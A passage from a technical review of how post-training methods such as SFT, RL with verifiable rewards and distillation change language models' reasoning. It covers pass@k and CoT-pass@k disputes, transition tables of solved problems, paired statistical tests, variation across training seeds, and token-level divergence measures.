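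Kim and colleagues trained the second student themselves. They used only training questions that the base model had solved at least once in 256 tries, and fine-tuned it on up to four correct responses per question from a stronger model, QwQ-32B. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%, but the student's pass@k curve fell below the base model's as k grew. The success rate fell to zero on seven of the 18 hardest solvable questions, well above what chance would explain, and 10 of the 34 questions in the next bin moved down.

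Kim and colleagues infer that distillation extends what a model can solve only when it brings in new knowledge, and that reasoning patterns alone make the model more reliable. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge, because the two students had different teachers and the second saw at most 30,000 responses, against 800,000 for the first. A strong teacher's solution to a question that the base model solves once in 256 tries may also contain methods the base model barely knows. The 13-point lead on AIME 2025 is a difference of four questions out of 30. The safer conclusion is that large-scale distillation from a strong teacher extended coverage here and a small, filtered version did not.

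### Gains by difficulty in a vision-language model

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL*, ran a similar comparison on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads both images and text. They used the same 34,000 questions for both recipes, adding long reasoning traces for SFT and, for RL, a reward for correct answers and a small one for format. They sorted the questions of five benchmarks by how often the model solved each one in 16 runs before either kind of training, from level 1 (at least 12 successes) to level 5 (at most one).

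SFT lowered accuracy at level 1. Its gains grew with difficulty and overtook those of RL at level 4, level 5 or both, depending on the benchmark. RL gained more evenly across the levels. The averages conceal this:

| | MathVision | MathVista | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.1% | 66.4% | 50.3% |
| SFT | 29.7% | 65.6% | 51.4% |
| RL | 29.0% | 72.6% | 55.1% |

SFT is slightly ahead on MathVision, a hard benchmark, but falls below the untrained model on MathVista, which has many easy questions about reading an image. So the ranking of the two recipes depends on the mix of difficulty in the test. Chen, Yu and colleagues attribute the losses on easy questions to overthinking, because the SFT model's responses were more than ten times as long as those of the other two models.

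This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that RL brought almost no gain on the hardest questions. Part of the difference is in how "hard" is defined. Level 5 here includes questions solved once in 16 runs. That 6% success rate corresponds to about 16 correct responses in 256, well above the bin where RLVR stalled on MATH-500.

### The dispute over pass@k

At large k, pass@k is roughly the share of questions outside the "never" bin, so it summarizes the bottom of a transition table in one number. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used it in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* to ask whether RLVR adds abilities the base model lacks. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with their RL-trained versions in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, sampling up to 1,024 responses per question.

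RL models led when k was small, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, which contains university-level science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model faster at finding solutions it could already reach, that it often shrinks the set of reachable problems, and that the base model bounds what the RL model can do.

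The lists of problems solved before and after RL form small transition tables. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 questions at least once. After RL, the model solved 19 of those 23 and no others, so it lost four and gained none. On a range of about 50 LiveCodeBench programming problems, the RL model lost four and gained one. The coding result is useful because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by guesswork.

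They also checked whether the base model could plausibly have written the RL model's responses. For two AIME questions, they computed the probability the base model assigned to each response, token by token. The RL model's responses were about as probable as the base model's own more probable ones. Two questions are too few to support the claim that every reasoning path was already in the base model.

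Other figures in the same paper are less one-sided than its conclusion. Yue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with six RL algorithms. On MATH-500, all six had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model's 96.2%, with the best at 97.4%. On a second test set, drawn from the same source as the training questions, three of the six beat the base model's pass@256, by at most 0.6 points. The loss of coverage depends heavily on when training stops. Between steps 150 and 450 of a GRPO run, pass@1 on the second test set rose from 25.1% to 28.3%, while pass@256 fell from 68.3% to 63.9%, compared with 69.1% for the base model.

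### Problems that enter and leave the solvable set

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 usually falls but reject the inference that RLVR teaches nothing new. Pass@256 is a net figure, so it can fall even when many new problems become solvable, as long as more stop being solvable.

Their explanation starts with how quickly pass@k saturates. RLVR often samples eight responses per problem. If one of the eight is right, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate

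$$\text{pass@}256 = 1 - \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{256} \approx 1 - 1.4 \times 10^{-15}.$$

Once a model solves a problem one time in eight, making it more reliable on that problem can raise pass@1 but cannot noticeably raise pass@256. The slope of pass@k with respect to the success rate $p$ is $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, which for $k = 256$ is 256 at $p = 0$ and about $4 \times 10^{-13}$ at $p = 1/8$. Chen, Zheng and colleagues call further updates on such a problem overtraining with respect to pass@256. These updates still concentrate the model's probability on responses that are already likely, which can make rare solutions to other problems rarer.

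A problem with a success rate far below one in eight can still be solved once in eight attempts by luck. Allowing for that uncertainty changes the result little. In their Bayesian version of the calculation, which initially assumes that all success rates are equally likely, about 97% of the potential benefit lies with problems that had no success in eight attempts.

They tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs (passes through the training set) on about 7,500 problems. Problems with seven or eight correct responses out of eight grew from 16.0% of the training weight to 64.3%. Averaged over Minerva and OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, pass@1 rose only from 37.3% at epoch 5 to 37.7% at epoch 20. Choosing between these two checkpoints by accuracy would therefore favor epoch 20, even though pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

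Chen, Zheng and colleagues added AIME 2025 to those two benchmarks to count entries and exits. The base model failed all 256 attempts on 265 problems and solved the other 711 at least once. In the table, an entry is a problem that only the trained model solved, and an exit is a problem that only the base model solved. Each row includes only problems that the successful model answered correctly at least the stated number of times.

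| Correct responses out of 256 | Entries at epoch 2 (of 265) | Entries at epoch 20 (of 265) | Exits at epoch 20 (of 711) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 70 | 38 | 152 |
| At least 2 | 27 | 17 | 91 |
| At least 5 | 3 | 3 | 32 |

By epoch 20 the model had lost a net 114 problems, even after 38 entries, but many of these entries are weak. If the success rate on a problem has not changed and the two models together produce one correct response, either model is equally likely to have produced it, so a single success after 256 failures is poor evidence of learning. Under the same assumption, the chance that all the correct responses come from the trained model is 25% when there are two and 3% when there are five. Only 3 of the 70 entries at epoch 2 have at least five successes.

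The exits are much stronger evidence of a real change than the entries. If both models were equally good on every problem, entries and exits would be about equally common at each threshold, but at five or more correct responses there are 3 entries and 32 exits. The run clearly lost problems that the base model could solve. It probably gained a few too, but fewer than the 70 counted. A second batch of 256 responses from the unchanged base model would show how many entries appear by luck.

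Answer extraction may also account for some entries. The base model's pass@256 scores in the paper's main results imply about 211 unsolved problems on these three benchmarks, not 265. In those results, a response counts as correct if any boxed expression in it matches the right answer. The tracking experiment seems to have used a stricter rule, so some entries could have come from a model putting its answer in the expected place.

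In the most direct test, Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained versions of the model that updated only on problems with a chosen number of successes in eight attempts. Updating only on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Updating only on problems with more successes tended to lower it, and the drop grew as the number of successes rose.

GRPO gets no signal from problems with no successes, so the experiment used rewards of +1 and −1 without GRPO's normalisation. Training then lowered the probability of the sampled wrong responses, which shifted probability to other responses. The base model can already solve some of these problems if given more attempts. A problem with a 99% chance of being solved in 256 attempts still has an 87% chance of producing no success in eight. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of training problems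 affects coverage, but not that the model learned to solve problems it previously could not.

Their full method gives most weight to problems with few successes and ignores those with four or more successes in eight attempts. Its pass@256 matched the base model's on OlympiadBench (78.5%) and beat it on Minerva (81.1% against 80.9%), MATH-500 (96.6% against 96.2%) and AIME 2025 (63.3% against 53.3%). The AIME gain is three questions from a single training run. On the other three benchmarks, the method mostly prevented losses. In exchange, it lost some pass@1 accuracy, scoring 37.1% on OlympiadBench where GRPO scored 39.6%.

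Dropping solved problems from training can lower accuracy for someone who gets only one attempt. In the vision-language study, removing the questions the model already solved in all eight attempts lowered average accuracy after RL from 55.1% to 52.8%. That recipe included a penalty for drifting from the original model, and Chen, Yu and colleagues think the easy questions helped because the penalty kept the model's behaviour on them stable.

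### Requiring a correct trace as well

Another objection to the pass@k argument is that the base model's late successes may be lucky. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, give an example from an AIME question about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. A 32-billion-parameter base model assumed that the rhombus was a square and misplaced the intersection of its diagonals, but pass@k counts the question as solved because the model's final answer, 480, was correct.

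Wen and colleagues proposed CoT-pass@k, which counts a response only if both the final answer and the reasoning are correct. It uses the same estimator as pass@k. In the earlier example of 8 responses with 2 right answers, pass@4 was 78.6%. If one of those two answers came from a flawed trace, CoT-pass@4 would be 50%.

Wen and colleagues compared the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, with DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RL model trained from it. The base model caught up under ordinary pass@k as k grew, as Yue and colleagues had found. Under CoT-pass@k, the RL model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which came out after the base model's training data ended. The RL model's advantage was much less apparent on MATH-500 and another competition set, because the base model soon found valid solutions. The RL model showed no improvement on Minerva, which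 Wen and colleagues attribute to training only on mathematics questions with integer answers.

They also offer a reason why rewarding answers should improve reasoning. Suppose a correct trace leads to the right answer with probability $\alpha$ and a flawed one with probability $\beta$, and that $\alpha > \beta$. If a fraction $p_c$ of traces is correct and the group of responses is large, the average GRPO advantages are

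$$\text{correct trace: } \frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{flawed trace: } \frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With $p_c = 0.2$, $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a correct trace gets +1.46 on average and a flawed one −0.36. Training therefore favours correct traces without anyone checking them. The argument covers the training questions and needs enough samples to include some successes, so it doesn't reach the problems that GRPO never solves. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that $\alpha > \beta$ can fail when a model has a wrong habit that happens to produce right answers, and training would then reinforce the habit.

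The weak point of CoT-pass@k is the judge. People cannot read hundreds of thousands of long solutions, so Wen and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judge each trace three times. They reported results for traces that passed at least once, at least twice, and all three times. Requiring three passes filters out random mistakes but does little about mistakes the judge makes consistently. Wen and colleagues also checked its verdicts by hand on some of the hardest problems, and they acknowledge that it is fallible.

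The two kinds of judging error can bias the comparison in opposite directions. Wrongly accepting flawed traces becomes a bigger problem as k grows, because one accepted trace is enough to count the question as solved. If a judge wrongly accepts 5% of flawed traces and a model produces 60 flawed traces with right answers, the chance that the judge accepts at least one is 95%. This would mostly help the base model and so understate the RL model's lead. Wrongly rejecting valid traces could create a false lead for the RL model. The judge's instructions list missing steps as an error, so the judge could reject a base model's valid solution for being short but accept a longer RL trace.

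Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky guesses by reading some of the traces themselves. They removed the easily guessable AIME 2024 questions and read traces for those that a 7-billion-parameter model solved less than 5% of the time. Leaving aside one unclear case, the base model had at least one valid trace on five of six such questions, and the RL model had one on four of six. On the hardest solvable questions of GSM8K, the base model had one on 24 of 25 and the RL model on 23 of 25. Lucky guesses therefore do not explain most of the base model's coverage in that comparison. The counts are tiny and the models are smaller than Wen and colleagues' pair, so this doesn't refute the AIME result, but human reading did not show the large difference in validity that automatic judging did.

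### Claims about new ability

Transition tables are good evidence that a recipe has made particular questions easier or harder for a model under a given prompt, token budget and grader, but much weaker evidence that it has added a new ability. If the base model solves a question 0.2% of the time, it has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts, so a trained model that solves it 20% of the time would probably appear to have gained one. That hundredfold improvement is useful in practice, but the base model could already produce the answer.

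The problem is worse with fewer attempts. *KARL* (Databricks AI Research, 2026) trained a search agent by RL and sorted its synthetic training questions by how many of 16 attempts succeeded before and after training. Of the questions the agent had never solved, 37.2% became partly solved. Of those it had always solved, only 6.4% became less reliable, and none became unsolved. Databricks calls the 37.2% direct evidence of expanded capabilities. But if the agent's true success rate on every "unsolved" question had been 3%, it would have solved 39% of them at least once in a second set of 16 attempts with no training.

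Databricks has better evidence from a related agent, trained to write reports from biomedical papers. The trained agent's best score in two attempts was higher than the untrained model's best in 16. Training also improved its scores at every number of attempts tested. So the crossover that Yue and colleagues found does not happen in all RL training. A search agent can also improve by finding better documents, which a model answering mathematics questions from memory cannot do.

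A table with no entries doesn't rule out new ability either, because a model may learn a better method for questions it could already solve. Kim and colleagues tested for this by fine-tuning the 1.5-billion-parameter base model on correct responses. Training on its own responses raised test accuracy from 62.6% to 63.4%, while training on the RL model's responses raised it to 74.2%, about level with the RL model itself. They infer that the RL model writes useful responses that were absent from the base model's output. That inference is too strong, because the same result would follow if such responses were only rare. Yang's finding that reach never exceeded 2.1 points is consistent with their being rare.

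A claim of new ability is worth taking seriously when the trained model repeatedly solves a question that the base model failed hundreds of times, the base model fails again on a fresh batch of attempts, and a reader finds the trained model's trace valid. Even then, the claim depends on the number of attempts, since 1,024 failures only put the base model's success rate below about 0.3%.

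## Separating real differences between questions from noise

The gains and losses in a transition table, like the score, come from a limited number of questions and responses, and usually from a single training run. Different questions, new responses or another training run would each give somewhat different numbers. The standard statistical tests account for variation from the choice of questions and the sampling of responses, but not for variation between training runs.

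### Sampling error

The standard error of a score is its typical distance from the score the model would get with unlimited data. For accuracy $s$ on $Q$ questions with one response each, it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{Q}}.$$

At 50% accuracy on one year's 30 AIME questions, the standard error is 9.1 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 18 points either side of the score. With 500 questions and the same accuracy, the standard error is 2.2 points.

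Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits this error in two. If the model solves question $q$ with probability $p_q$ and writes $K$ responses to each question, then

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{Q}\left(\text{Var}(p_q) + \frac{\text{mean of } p_q(1-p_q)}{K}\right).$$

The first term is question noise, which depends on the questions that happen to be in the benchmark. Only adding questions reduces it. The second is response noise, the luck in the model's individual answers, and it shrinks as $K$ grows. How much extra responses help therefore depends on how the success rates are spread. The table gives the standard error, in points, for three models that all score 50% on 30 questions:

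| Success rates | 1 response each | 4 responses | 64 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every question always or never solved | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 100% | 9.1 | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Every question solved half the time | 9.1 | 4.6 | 1.1 |

Treating the 64 × 30 = 1,920 responses as independent is a common mistake. It gives 1.1 points in every row, which is right only for the last model.

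Setting the temperature to zero doesn't solve the problem either. Miller gives the example of true/false questions whose success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature zero the model always picks its likelier answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. This removes the response noise but triples the variance between questions.

Most claims about recipes are about mathematical ability in general, and Wang (2025) argues in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that such claims must account for question noise. Question noise doesn't matter to someone who cares only about those 30 questions.

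*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* measured response noise by evaluating nine open models 20 times each. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024, which has 30 questions, and 13 points on AMC 2023, which has 40. The paper describes variation of 5 to 15 points as a standard deviation, but the standard deviation of scores on 30 independently answered questions cannot be much above 9 points, so the largest figures are probably ranges. It recommends averaging at least ten evaluations. It also found that the gains of several recent RL recipes over a 1.5-billion-parameter base model fell within the spread of the base model's scores. This is a good reason to distrust a single evaluation but weaker evidence that the recipes do nothing, because two averages can differ reliably even when the individual scores overlap.

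### Comparing two recipes on the same questions

When two models answer the same questions, an unusually hard set lowers both scores. A paired comparison uses this by taking the difference between the models on each question and computing the standard error of the average difference. The variance of that difference is

$$\text{Var}(A - B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A, B),$$

so the more the models agree on which questions are hard, the smaller the error.

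In an invented example, we compare two pairs of recipes on 500 questions, with one response per question. In both pairs, the second recipe solves 10 more questions than the first. A gain is a question that only the second recipe solves, and a loss is one that only the first solves.

| | Gains | Losses | Difference | z | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 60 | 50 | +2 points | 0.95 | −2.1 to +6.1 points |
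| Pair 2 | 12 | 2 | +2 points | 2.67 | +0.5 to +3.5 points |

The z values come from McNemar's test, which ignores every question on which the recipes agree. If the recipes are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss. With $g$ gains and $l$ losses, the expected number of gains is $(g+l)/2$ and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{g+l}/2$. The number of standard deviations by which the gains exceed expectation is then

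$$z = \frac{g-l}{\sqrt{g+l}}.$$

This is $10/\sqrt{110} = 0.95$ for pair 1 and $10/\sqrt{14} = 2.67$ for pair 2. Equally good recipes would produce an imbalance at least as large as pair 1's about 34% of the time, and one at least as large as pair 2's about 0.8% of the time. Pair 2 has only 14 disagreements, so it is safer to compute the coin-toss probability exactly, which gives 1.3%. Pair 1's result doesn't show that its recipes are equally good, because the interval includes a difference of 6 points.

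Without pairing, the standard error at about 50% accuracy would be 3.2 points for both pairs, and neither difference would be distinguishable from noise. The intervals in the table use the standard error formula from *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), $\sqrt{(g+l) - (g-l)^2/Q}\,/\,Q$. In that paper's fine-tuning experiments, paired standard errors ranged from 18% to 91% of the unpaired ones, so the benefit of pairing varies a lot.

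A large number of changed questions does not by itself show that a model has become better or worse. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) used a one-sided McNemar's test to check whether compressing a model harms it. They first ran the same 8-billion-parameter model twice on 25,282 questions, with the same command. Hardware rounding errors alone changed the result on 1.3% of questions, but accuracy moved by only 0.02 points. One compressed version changed the result on 8.7% of questions with almost no effect on accuracy. Another changed 9.0% and lost 0.79 points, a drop that chance would produce about twice in 100,000 tries.

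McNemar's test requires a single right-or-wrong result per model and question. When each model gives several responses per question, the analyst can average the results for each question and compute the standard error of the differences in success rate. For a typical pair of models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that the smallest difference that reaches the usual 5% threshold is 11 points in an unpaired comparison with one response per question from each model. Pairing alone or averaging alone lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to 2 to 4 points.

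*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) uses an analysis of variance to extend the paired comparison to more than two models. With only two models, the analysis gives the same result as the paired test.

### The paired bootstrap

The formulas above are enough for an average score. For pass@k and other quantities without a convenient formula, the usual method is a paired bootstrap over questions. A program draws 500 questions at random from the original 500, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps both models' responses to each drawn question together, recomputes the difference between the models, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of these differences is the confidence interval. For pair 1 in the example, this would give roughly the same interval as the formula.

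A paired bootstrap can also make a training comparison much more sensitive. Wang compared two training runs from the same checkpoint on 500 software-engineering tasks. An unpaired bootstrap could not distinguish the runs. Pairing the results by task gave a z-score of 1.7, and also averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) applies a related bootstrap to whole pass@k curves. Estimates at neighbouring values of $k$ are computed from the same responses and are almost perfectly correlated, so the method gives each question one random weight and uses it at every $k$. In one simulated comparison, this method detected a real loss 22% of the time, against 11% for a standard correction that treats each $k$ as a separate test.

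Yang also calculated how best to allocate about a million responses to detect a small loss in pass@k. The chance of detecting it was 88% with 4,000 questions and 128 responses per question from each model, but 49% with 1,000 questions and 512 responses. Wang finds that response noise is usually larger than question noise in paired comparisons, and recommends averaging more responses. The two results are compatible because the first few responses per question remove most of the response noise, and Yang's comparison starts at 128.

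### Variation between training runs

With enough responses to a single question, we can show that a model's accuracy on it really changed. Yang gives two AIME problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter base model solved 14 times each in 128 attempts. After RL training, the model solved one 105 times in 128 and never solved the other. Luck in the responses cannot explain that difference, because it also appears when Yang splits the trained model's responses into two halves of 64. The first problem had 53 and 52 correct responses, and the second had none in either half.

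But all of this evidence is about particular trained models. In the invented example, a z of 2.67 is good evidence that one model is better than the other. It doesn't show that the same recipe would produce the better model again if both recipes were rerun.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, tested this by fine-tuning a model three times to reason in Greek. They changed only the random seed, which set the initial values of the newly added weights and the order of the data. The three models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on the same 1,000 questions. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured, and they estimated that the variation from training was about twice the sampling error.

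Much of the drop in the low-scoring run came from logic questions, and the model left out the requested answer line in 41% of its responses, against 10% and 3% in the other two runs. So the seed can also affect the score by changing how often the model follows the answer format. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points between runs, detecting a 6.3-point difference between two recipes would take about 11 runs of each, and a 3.2-point difference about 40. These run counts are rough because three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation well.

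RL runs vary too. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares GRPO with Cue-GRPO, a variant that gives more credit to rare correct solutions. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each method on three seeds and tested the results on AIME:

| Training seed | pass@1, Cue-GRPO | pass@1, GRPO | pass@256, Cue-GRPO | pass@256, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.3% | 8.4% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| 42 | 8.6% | 7.6% | 52.2% | 47.8% |
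| 123 | 8.2% | 8.7% | 46.7% | 44.4% |

At pass@1, Cue-GRPO beats GRPO by a full point with seed 42, which the main experiment used, but GRPO scores higher with the other two seeds. Cue-GRPO's lead at pass@256 is more convincing because it appears with all three seeds, though this would happen by chance one time in eight if the methods were equally good.

Noise between seeds affects other measures as well as accuracy. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained models with two rewards, using three seeds for each, and measured how strongly their behaviour depended on their written reasoning. The seeds made more difference than the choice of reward. Every run gave a statistically significant result on its own, but with one of the rewards the effect was positive for two seeds and negative for the third.

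### The noise ceiling

When training runs vary this much, a second run may not improve the same questions as the first. Duan (2026) measured this in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, using 18 training runs from two 1.5-billion-parameter base models and up to 1,532 competition problems. Eight runs started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned to write long traces, and ten started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had not. Sixteen were public checkpoints, mostly trained by RL, and Duan trained the other two by on-policy distillation.

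The base models wrote 256 responses to most problems and the trained models 64. Duan concentrated on problems that the base model solved at least once but less than about 10% of the time. The method has four steps:

1. For each run and problem, compute the gain, which is the trained model's success rate minus the base model's.
2. Split the runs into two halves and average the gains within each half. Correlate the two lists of averages across problems, using ranks. Repeat for every possible split and call the average correlation $r$.
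3. Each list in step 2 uses only half the runs, and an average over all of them is more reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates that reliability as $R = 2r/(1+r)$.
4. Take the square root of $R$. This is the noise ceiling, the highest correlation with the average gains that any prediction made before training can be expected to reach.

If $r$ is 0.68, then $R = 1.36/1.68 = 0.81$ and the ceiling is $\sqrt{0.81} = 0.90$. $R$ is the share of the variance in the average gains that a similar set of runs would reproduce. A perfect predictor of the reproducible part therefore explains 81% of the variance in the measured gains, and its correlation with them is the square root of that share.

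Runs that share a lineage would agree for that reason alone, so Duan's main estimates use only independent runs:

| Base model | R1-Distill-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems analysed | 156 | 249 |
| Runs with no shared lineage | 5 | 8 |
| Ceiling from those runs | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Share of one run's variance common to all runs | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Share from luck in the 64 responses | 0.05 | 0.07 |
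| Remainder, specific to the run | 0.67 | 0.57 |

The ceiling can be 0.9 when the common share is only 0.36 because the ceiling applies to an average over several runs. Averaging eight runs keeps the common 0.36 and shrinks the other 0.64 to 0.08. The common part is then 0.36/0.44, or 82%, of the total, and the square root of 0.82 is about 0.90. The average of several runs is therefore a reliable guide to which problems improve, unlike any single run.

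Every gain subtracts the same estimate of the base model's success rate, which could inflate the agreement. If that estimate is too low for a problem by chance, all the runs appear to improve on that problem. When Duan repeated the analysis with separate base responses for the two halves, the ceilings fell to 0.80 and 0.84, so some of the agreement was an artefact, but most of it remained.

Answer format can also create agreement. The Qwen base model often failed to finish with a boxed answer, and training corrected this in run after run. The 249 problems exclude those where more than a quarter of the base responses failed to finish with a boxed answer. Including those problems raises the common share from 0.36 to 0.87.

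### What predicts the gains

The gains that runs have in common are largely specific to the base model. On 152 problems that both base models solved sometimes, but no more than half the time, the average gains from one base correlated at only 0.25 with those from the other. Noise is not the main reason for the low correlation, because the ceilings on those problems were about 0.9 for both bases. The two sets of models had very different token limits, about 32,000 and 3,000, which may account for some of the difference.

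Signals available before training explained less than half of the common part. For R1-Distill-1.5B, the best signal was the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, which correlated with the average gains at 0.52. The ceiling for the runs and problems in that test was 0.95, so the signal explains $0.52^2/0.95^2 = 0.30$ of the explainable variance. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the share is 0.24. The base model's own success rate, which recipes often use to choose training problems, correlated less strongly, at 0.19 and 0.29. Labels for topic, number of steps and other features of the problem explained almost nothing.

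Another trained checkpoint predicted gains better than the earlier signals did. Duan held out each run in turn and predicted its gains from a single checkpoint of a different lineage. The correlation averaged 0.52 for R1-Distill-1.5B and 0.34 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, compared with 0.33 and 0.17 for all the earlier signals combined. With separate base responses, the checkpoint's correlations fell to 0.37 and 0.28, still higher than those of the individual signals.

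This is probably because the checkpoint was already trained from the same base model, so its gains directly include the common part. The base model's success rate measures how often it is right, but not what it does when it is wrong. In Yang's study, RL models that stopped solving a problem entirely usually repeated one wrong answer, often the base model's most frequent mistake. Two problems with the same base success rate can therefore turn out very differently if the base model's wrong answers vary on one and are mostly the same on the other. Duan did not test this explanation.

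All of Duan's estimates come from 1.5-billion-parameter models and competition mathematics, and the main ones come from problems the base model rarely solves. Gains may not be equally repeatable in larger models or on easier questions.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a researcher trains one model with each of two recipes, and the first recipe's model solves 40 questions that the base model did not. Some of those are questions that almost any training run from that base would solve, so they are weak evidence about the recipe. Whether the model solves others depends on the seed, the data order or when training stopped, so a second run of the same recipe might not solve them. With only one run per recipe, the researcher cannot distinguish either group from the questions that the recipe itself makes solvable.

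Duan's data also cannot separate the effects of recipes from those of seeds. The public checkpoints differ in both, so the run-specific 57–67% mixes the two. Some of it may not be random, however. The average gains of the two models that Duan distilled from another trained model correlated at 0.82 with that teacher's gains, compared with a typical 0.50 between runs of different lineages.

Distinguishing the effect of a recipe from that of the random seed requires several runs of each recipe, all with the same base model, questions, token budget and grader. If the sets of questions that improve overlap more between runs of the same recipe than between runs of different recipes, that is evidence that the recipe affects which questions improve. With only two or three runs of each recipe, this comparison can detect large effects but will miss most small ones.

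## Where training changes next-token predictions

Repeated training runs can show which questions a recipe tends to improve, but not what the trained model does differently while working on them. Comparing the next-token predictions of the base and trained models along a trace shows at which tokens they differ.

### Measuring the difference at one position

A researcher takes a finished trace, gives both models the question and a prefix of the trace, and measures how much their next-token probabilities differ. Repeating this for every prefix gives one number per position. Because the text already exists, one pass through each model covers the whole trace. In a summary of *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen Pilot Team argues that next-token predictions are the right thing to compare because they fully characterise a model's behaviour.

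Write $p(v)$ for the base model's probability of token $v$, $q(v)$ for the trained model's, and $m$ for the average of the two distributions. The usual measures are entropy, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence:

$$H(p) = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(p \parallel q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

$$D_{\text{JS}}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(p \parallel m) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(q \parallel m).$$

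Entropy measures how uncertain one model is about the next token. It is zero when the model is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more alternatives. KL and JS divergence compare the next-token distributions of two models. KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the first model's probability to the second's, over tokens drawn from the first model's distribution, so swapping the models can change the result. JS divergence is the same in either order. With natural logarithms, all three are measured in nats, and JS divergence is at most $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

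In this invented example, the only possible next tokens are "So" and "Wait":

| Position | Base: So / Wait | Trained: So / Wait | Entropy, base → trained | KL, base first | KL, trained first | JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% / 20% | 25% / 75% | 0.50 → 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 97% / 3% | 60% / 40% | 0.13 → 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 99.99% / 0.01% | 99% / 1% | 0.001 → 0.056 | 0.009 | 0.036 | 0.003 |

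At position 1, the most probable token changes, but entropy stays nearly the same. At position 2, the most probable token stays the same, but entropy rises fivefold. At position 3, "Wait" becomes a hundred times more probable, yet all the divergences are tiny because the model will still almost never write it. *Not Every Token Is Worth Distilling* (2026) prefers JS divergence to log-ratios because log-ratios don't reflect how much probability is involved.

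The two directions of KL divergence also correspond to different recipes. According to *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026), SFT on a teacher's text corresponds to KL(teacher ‖ student), which penalises the student for giving low probability to tokens the teacher uses. On-policy distillation usually uses KL(student ‖ teacher), which penalises the student for using tokens the teacher would avoid.

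### Whose traces to score

The comparison needs a trace, and the result depends on which model wrote it. If $P$ and $Q$ are two models' distributions over whole responses, the KL divergence between them is a sum over positions:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim P}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid y_{<t}) \parallel Q(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

The average is over prefixes generated by $P$, so scoring the trained model's traces shows how the base model would have to change to generate them. Scoring the base model's traces instead shows how training changed predictions on text that the trained model may no longer generate.

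In *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distilled Qwen3-8B into a 1.7-billion-parameter student. They had the student write responses before and after training, then scored all 1.84 million tokens under both versions of the student. Training changed the probability of the written token by more than a factor of 2.7 (1 nat of log-probability) at 7.1% of positions in the responses written before training and 8.5% in those written after. These large changes were mostly decreases in the earlier responses and mostly increases in the later ones.

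Those opposite signs come from which model generated the tokens, so they are not evidence about the recipe. At any prefix, the average log-ratio on a model's own samples is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so each model on average gives its own tokens at least as much probability as the other model does. Someone who scored only one set of samples could easily mistake this for an effect of training.

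### Sparse changes under RLVR

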